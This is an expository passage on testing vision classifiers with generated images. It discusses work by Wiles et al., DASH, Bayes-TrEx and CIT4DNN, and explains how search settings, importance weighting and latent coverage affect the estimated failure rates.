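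Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used generated images to find errors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They generated images of a class with Imagen, a text-to-image model, and used a captioning model to describe the ones the classifier got wrong. They then generated new images from each description to see whether the error became more common. With a plain prompt for a fly, the classifier labelled 0.0014% of the images "bee". Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised this to 0.72%, about 500 times the original rate. The classifier labelled a crayfish as a chain-link fence in 0.00047% of images with the plain prompt and in 1.73% when the crayfish was in a net.

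Wiles and colleagues then took 30 photographs from Google for each prompt. The classifier mistook flies for bees in none of the photographs of flies and two of the photographs of flies on flowers. It mistook crayfish for fences in none of the photographs of crayfish and four of the photographs of crayfish in nets. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p-values of 0.49 and 0.11).

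A larger check covered 36 more pairs of classes, with up to 100 photographs per prompt and five ResNet-50s. For six pairs, the error occurred in photographs and was more common with the description. For example, the classifiers mistook 1.1% of robins for hummingbirds, but 10.3% of flying robins. For the other 30 pairs, the error never occurred in a photograph. These are two of the matches and two of the mismatches:

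| True class and description | Wrong class | Generated, plain prompt | Generated, with description | Photographs, plain prompt | Photographs, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse on a small island at the horizon | Submarine | 0.04% | 12.5% | 0.38% | 2.68% |
| Lighter with a flame | Candle | 5.37% | 41.67% | 0.65% | 2.63% |
| White envelope with a red dot | Ping-pong ball | 1.04% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
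| White, fluffy feather boa | Maltese dog | 4.59% | 41.67% | 0% | 0% |

Wiles and colleagues think that 100 photographs were too few to reveal the missing errors. That is plausible for an error that occurs 1% of the time, but one that occurs 75% of the time should have appeared. Either few of the photographs matched the description, or the error depends on how Imagen renders envelopes.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, found far more matches by using generated failures as search queries. They tested vision-language models with the question "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and the same question for 379 other objects. For each object, they adjusted the input to a diffusion model to minimise:

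−log p("Yes") − log(1 − p(object))

p("Yes") is the probability that the tested model answers "Yes", and p(object) is a separate detector's confidence that the object is there. The second term keeps the search from producing an image that actually contains a leopard. Each object had 50 such images, and for each one the program retrieved 20 similar pictures from a web collection of billions. It kept the pictures for which the model answered "Yes" and the detector found no such object, then looked for more pictures like them.

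Failures on generated images can lead to large groups of failures on real images. For PaliGemma, one of three tested models, the generated queries led to 221,700 real images in 3,895 clusters, compared with 99,300 images in 1,892 clusters for queries written by a language model. Some of the associations were hard to guess, such as pictures of beads in which the model reported a leopard. The counts don't measure how often the model errs, because the program picked the worst cases from an enormous collection. Some of the images may also contain the object after all, because a detector labelled them.

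A classifier's failure rate on generated images can also overstate its failure rate on real ones. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), a skin-lesion classifier recognised 1,048 of 1,061 real melanomas (98.8%), but a lower percentage, though still most, of 1,000 melanomas generated with StyleGAN2.

### How the settings determine the failure rate

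Speth and colleagues varied two settings of their gradient search on the standard traffic-sign classifier. With a sampling range of s, each latent coordinate starts at a random value between −s and s. The search limit is the most by which the search can then change each coordinate. Each failure rate below comes from 8,600 images, 200 per class:

| Search limit | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 |
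|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 0% | 2.15% | 7.86% | 18.10% | 32.77% |
| 0.5 | 65.12% | 68.49% | 75.87% | 84.06% | 89.48% |
| 1 | 86.05% | 87.19% | 90.79% | 94.74% | 96.57% |

The classifier was the same throughout, and its error rate on real test images was 10.9%. A tester could report almost any failure rate from 0% to 96.57% by choosing the settings.

The results for s = 0 also come from only 43 distinct images, although 8,600 were generated. Every search for a given class starts at the same point and follows the same steps, so all 200 images of that class are identical. The 65.12% is 28 of the 43 images, and the 86.05% is 37.

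The failure rate also depends on the mix of classes. The tests contain equal numbers of every sign, but some signs are much more common than others on the road. Weighting each class by its number of training images would lower the failure rate at the default settings from 75.8% to about 69%.

Even without a search, the failure rate from random sampling depends on the range. A number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so a vector of 16 such numbers has a typical length of √(16/3) = 2.3. For a standard normal distribution, the average square is 1 and the typical length is √16 = 4. A normal draw has a 68.3% chance of falling between −1 and 1 in one coordinate, but a 0.683¹⁶ = 0.2% chance in all 16. The random tests at s = 1 therefore leave out 99.8% of the distribution that the VAE was trained to match.

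A uniform range of about 1.73 would give vectors a typical length of 4, the same as normal draws. If length were all that mattered, the failure rate for normal draws would lie between the 18.10% and 32.77% in the table. But Speth and colleagues note that vectors far from the centre can decode into unrealistic images, so the higher rates may partly reflect decoder failures. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) found that other generators can also produce distorted images from regions of latent vectors that are statistically ordinary.

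### Failure probability and importance weights

To get a rate that doesn't depend on the search, the tester has to fix the distribution of the latent vectors. Let p(z) be that distribution, usually the standard normal, and let f(z) be 1 if the decoded image is a true failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is:

μ = ∫ f(z) p(z) dz ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(zᵢ), with z₁, …, zₙ drawn from p

The sum is simply the share of failures among n random images. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, point out that this estimate is inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare, and that speeding up the process can give misleading probabilities. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws from another distribution q that produces more failures, and gives each one a weight:

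μ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(zᵢ) · p(zᵢ) / q(zᵢ), with z₁, …, zₙ drawn from q

Suppose digits with thin strokes make up 1% of the latent distribution. The tested model misclassifies half of them and 1% of all other digits, so μ is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.49%. A tester who draws 500 images from each group would expect 250 errors on thin digits and 5 on the others, a raw failure rate of 25.5%. The weight is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 for a thin digit and 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 for any other, so the corrected estimate is:

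(250 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 1.49%

The five errors on ordinary digits contribute two thirds of the estimate. If there had by chance been eight such errors instead of five, the estimate would have been 2.08%.

The method works only if the tester can calculate q and q is above zero wherever failures occur. Uniform draws from −1 to 1 break the second condition, since no weight can make up for vectors the tester never draws. For the gradient search, q is unknown because the end point depends on the classifier's gradients at every step, so a tester can't convert the 75.87% into a failure probability. The search can still help the tester choose q. For example, the tester could draw half the vectors from p and half from normal distributions centred on failures the search found. Then q would be at least half of p everywhere, so no weight could exceed 2.

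### Sampling at a chosen confidence

*Bayes-TrEx* also takes the latent distribution into account, but it looks for typical examples of a behaviour instead of a rate. The tester chooses a target, such as a probability of 1 for the digit 4. The method then samples latent vectors in proportion to:

p(z) · exp(−(1 − c(z))² / (2σ²))

Here c(z) is the probability that the tested model assigns to "4" for the decoded image, and σ is 0.05. The exponential is 0.98 if c is 0.99, but 0.0003 if c is 0.80. The sampler moves through the latent space in small steps and, over a long run, visits each vector in proportion to its score. If two vectors have the same c, it visits the more plausible one more often.

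To find confident errors, the researchers trained a GAN on every digit except one and sampled images that the classifier confidently labelled as the missing digit. The classifier labelled some thin 8s as 1s, and some 6s and 9s as 4s. They also tested a network that counts objects in computer-rendered scenes, where the program that draws the scene supplies the correct label. The network was 97.1% confident that a scene of cubes and cylinders contained a sphere. Removing one small red cylinder reduced its confidence to 0.1%.

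A test set contains few confident errors or ambiguous images. Among 10,000 MNIST test images, the researchers found 84 apparent high-confidence errors, but inspection showed that 60 of these images were mislabeled. The classifier gave two classes probabilities between 40% and 60% on only 12 test images, covering 10 pairs of digits, while the sampler found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 possible pairs.

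Tests on generated images also showed that the more accurate of two classifiers was less reliable when it was confident. One classifier, trained on house numbers, was 61% accurate on MNIST, and another that had also adapted to unlabelled MNIST digits was 71% accurate. Each was tested on 100 generated digits that it labelled with high confidence. The first was right 80% of the time and the second 72%.

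None of these results gives the probability of a confident error in use. When the generator leaves out one digit, every generated image that the classifier confidently labels as that digit is mislabeled by design, whether such images are common or extremely rare.

### From the latent distribution to real images

Even an exact value of μ is only a failure rate on generated images. Estimating the failure rate in use also requires weighting each kind of image by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the generator's output. Wiles and colleagues cite an estimate that one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but found a blue one in about 9% of Imagen's crayfish images. An error on a blue crayfish should therefore count for about a thousandth as much as it does in the failure rate on generated images.

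Testers rarely know these frequencies, and the rate on generated images can be far too low as well as too high. With plain prompts, the ResNet-50 failed on 0.11% of generated Persian cats, compared with 16% of those in ImageNet test photographs. The rates were 0.48% and 8% for flies, and 0.93% and 18% for crayfish. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen produces more conventional images. In *Dataset Creation for Visual Entailment using Generative AI* (2025), a model trained on real images to judge whether an image supports a sentence also scored higher on generated test images than on real ones.

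How often a classifier makes a given mistake also depends on which generator made the images. The classifier mistook flies on flowers for bees in 0.72% of Imagen's images, but in nine of 30 (30%) from DALL·E 2, another text-to-image model.

In some cases the weights don't exist. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, point out that a VAE or GAN maps a low-dimensional latent space to higher-dimensional images. The generated images probably form a lower-dimensional set than real images do, and so cover none of the real distribution, just as a line covers none of the area of a square. A classifier can then be right on every generated image and wrong on every real one, even if each real image has a generated one very close to it.

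Odunlami and colleagues built such a classifier for pictures of big cats and bears. They had four recent text-to-image models recreate up to 10,400 ImageNet photographs from captions, producing 32,200 images in all. They then trained a network on generated images with correct labels and real images with reversed labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated images and as high as 99.25% on real ones. Nobody would train a classifier this way by accident, but the example shows that results on generated images alone can't rule out failure on real ones.

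Ordinary training gave much more reassuring results. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 architectures on generated images only. For each generator, the architectures with more errors on generated images also tended to have more on real ones, with an r² of up to 0.92. Generated images can therefore help a tester rank classifiers. The two error rates can still differ, since r² would be 1 even if the real rate were always ten times the generated one. The experiment also didn't cover classifiers trained on real images, which are what testers usually have.

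A guarantee about real images is possible if the classifier's output can't change abruptly. Suppose a positive score means "cat", a generated cat scores 2, and the score changes by at most 4 per unit of distance between images. The classifier then outputs "cat" for every image within a distance of 0.5. If the true class probabilities also change gradually, the classifier can be worse than the best possible one only on real images that are too far from every correctly classified generated image for the guarantee to cover. The tester would need to know both rates of change and how far real images are from generated ones to use this result.

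### When a test finds no failures

If n independently drawn images contain no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. This bound applies only to the distribution that the images come from. Speth and colleagues' test with s = 0 and no search found no failures in 8,600 images, but this does not justify a bound of 0.035%, because only 43 of the images were distinct. All 43 came from the exact centre of the latent space, so the result does not extend to s = 1, where the same classifier failed on 7.86% of images.

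If a search finds nothing, the search itself may be at fault. *Bayes-TrEx* checked for this after its sampler rarely found ambiguous digits with a GAN. The researchers trained a second classifier to be unsure between each digit and the next, and the sampler found ambiguous images for all ten pairs with the same GAN. This suggests that the original classifier was seldom unsure about the GAN's digits. But ambiguous images were common for the second classifier, so the check doesn't show that the sampler could find a small failure region.

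Another approach is to spread the tests systematically over the latent space. *Input Distribution Coverage*, by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, proposes a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests covers the space, and Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) use it to generate images with a program called CIT4DNN. The program divides each latent coordinate into intervals of equal probability. With four intervals, the boundaries between them are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. It then chooses vectors so that, for any three coordinates, every combination of intervals occurs in at least one test.

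For MNIST, the VAE had nine useful coordinates, which CIT4DNN divided into 20 intervals each. There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine coordinates and 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice, or 672,000 combinations. Because every image covers 84 of them, 14,658 images were enough for 100% coverage. The full nine-coordinate space has 20⁹ boxes, about 512 billion, so the test reached at most about one box in 35 million. It could easily miss a failure that requires four particular features at once, or a failure that affects only part of a box.

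High coverage doesn't necessarily mean more failures either. On MNIST, SINVAD covered far fewer combinations than CIT4DNN but found 842 failures in five hours, compared with 671 for one pass of CIT4DNN. A second pass of CIT4DNN with the coordinates shuffled took less than a minute and raised its count to 1,339.

In both cases, a "failure" was an image on which two classifiers disagreed. Nobody checked the images by hand, and the method misses any error that both classifiers make. In another run, the two MNIST classifiers disagreed on 5.2% of the images that CIT4DNN generated from the central 99% of the latent distribution. Given their accuracies, they could disagree on at most 2.4% of real test images. CIT4DNN's images, like LATTE's, were therefore evidently harder to classify than real ones or less often valid.

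CIT4DNN can also test rare images. The lengths of normal random vectors cluster around a typical value, so rare vectors are unusually short or long. In a region that contains only 0.01% of the latent distribution, the MNIST classifiers disagreed on 19.6% of images. For house numbers, disagreement rose from 18.6% to 24.6%, but for two networks that steer a simulated car it stayed at 6.0%. Random sampling reaches this region so rarely that 1.5 billion draws covered only 88% of the MNIST combinations. Failures from this region need to be weighted before they are added to an overall rate, because even if every image in the region were a failure, the region would add only 0.01 percentage points to μ.

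Even full coverage of a latent space leaves out images that the decoder can't produce. CIT4DNN reached 100% latent coverage on MNIST, house numbers and simulated driving scenes. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues measured what share of the real test images had a generated image close to them, as judged by the features of another network. With their chosen VAEs, this share was 75% for MNIST and 77% for house numbers, but only 27% for the driving scenes.

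Other coverage measures can mislead in a different way, because invalid images can raise them. In their 2021 study of test generators that don't use a latent space, Dola and colleagues measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that respond strongly to at least one test. For one generator, 100 valid images gave coverage of 0.692, and adding 100 invalid ones raised it to 0.808.

The images that a generator rarely or never produces are often the ones that matter most. Wiles and colleagues mention an ImageNet training photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky, which a generator would almost never produce when asked for a lawnmower. Speth and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find failure regions that are absent from the training data. If the data contain no signs covered in snow, for example, searching longer or increasing latent coverage won't show how the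 classifier responds to one. Speth and colleagues recommend adding tests that experts design for the task.
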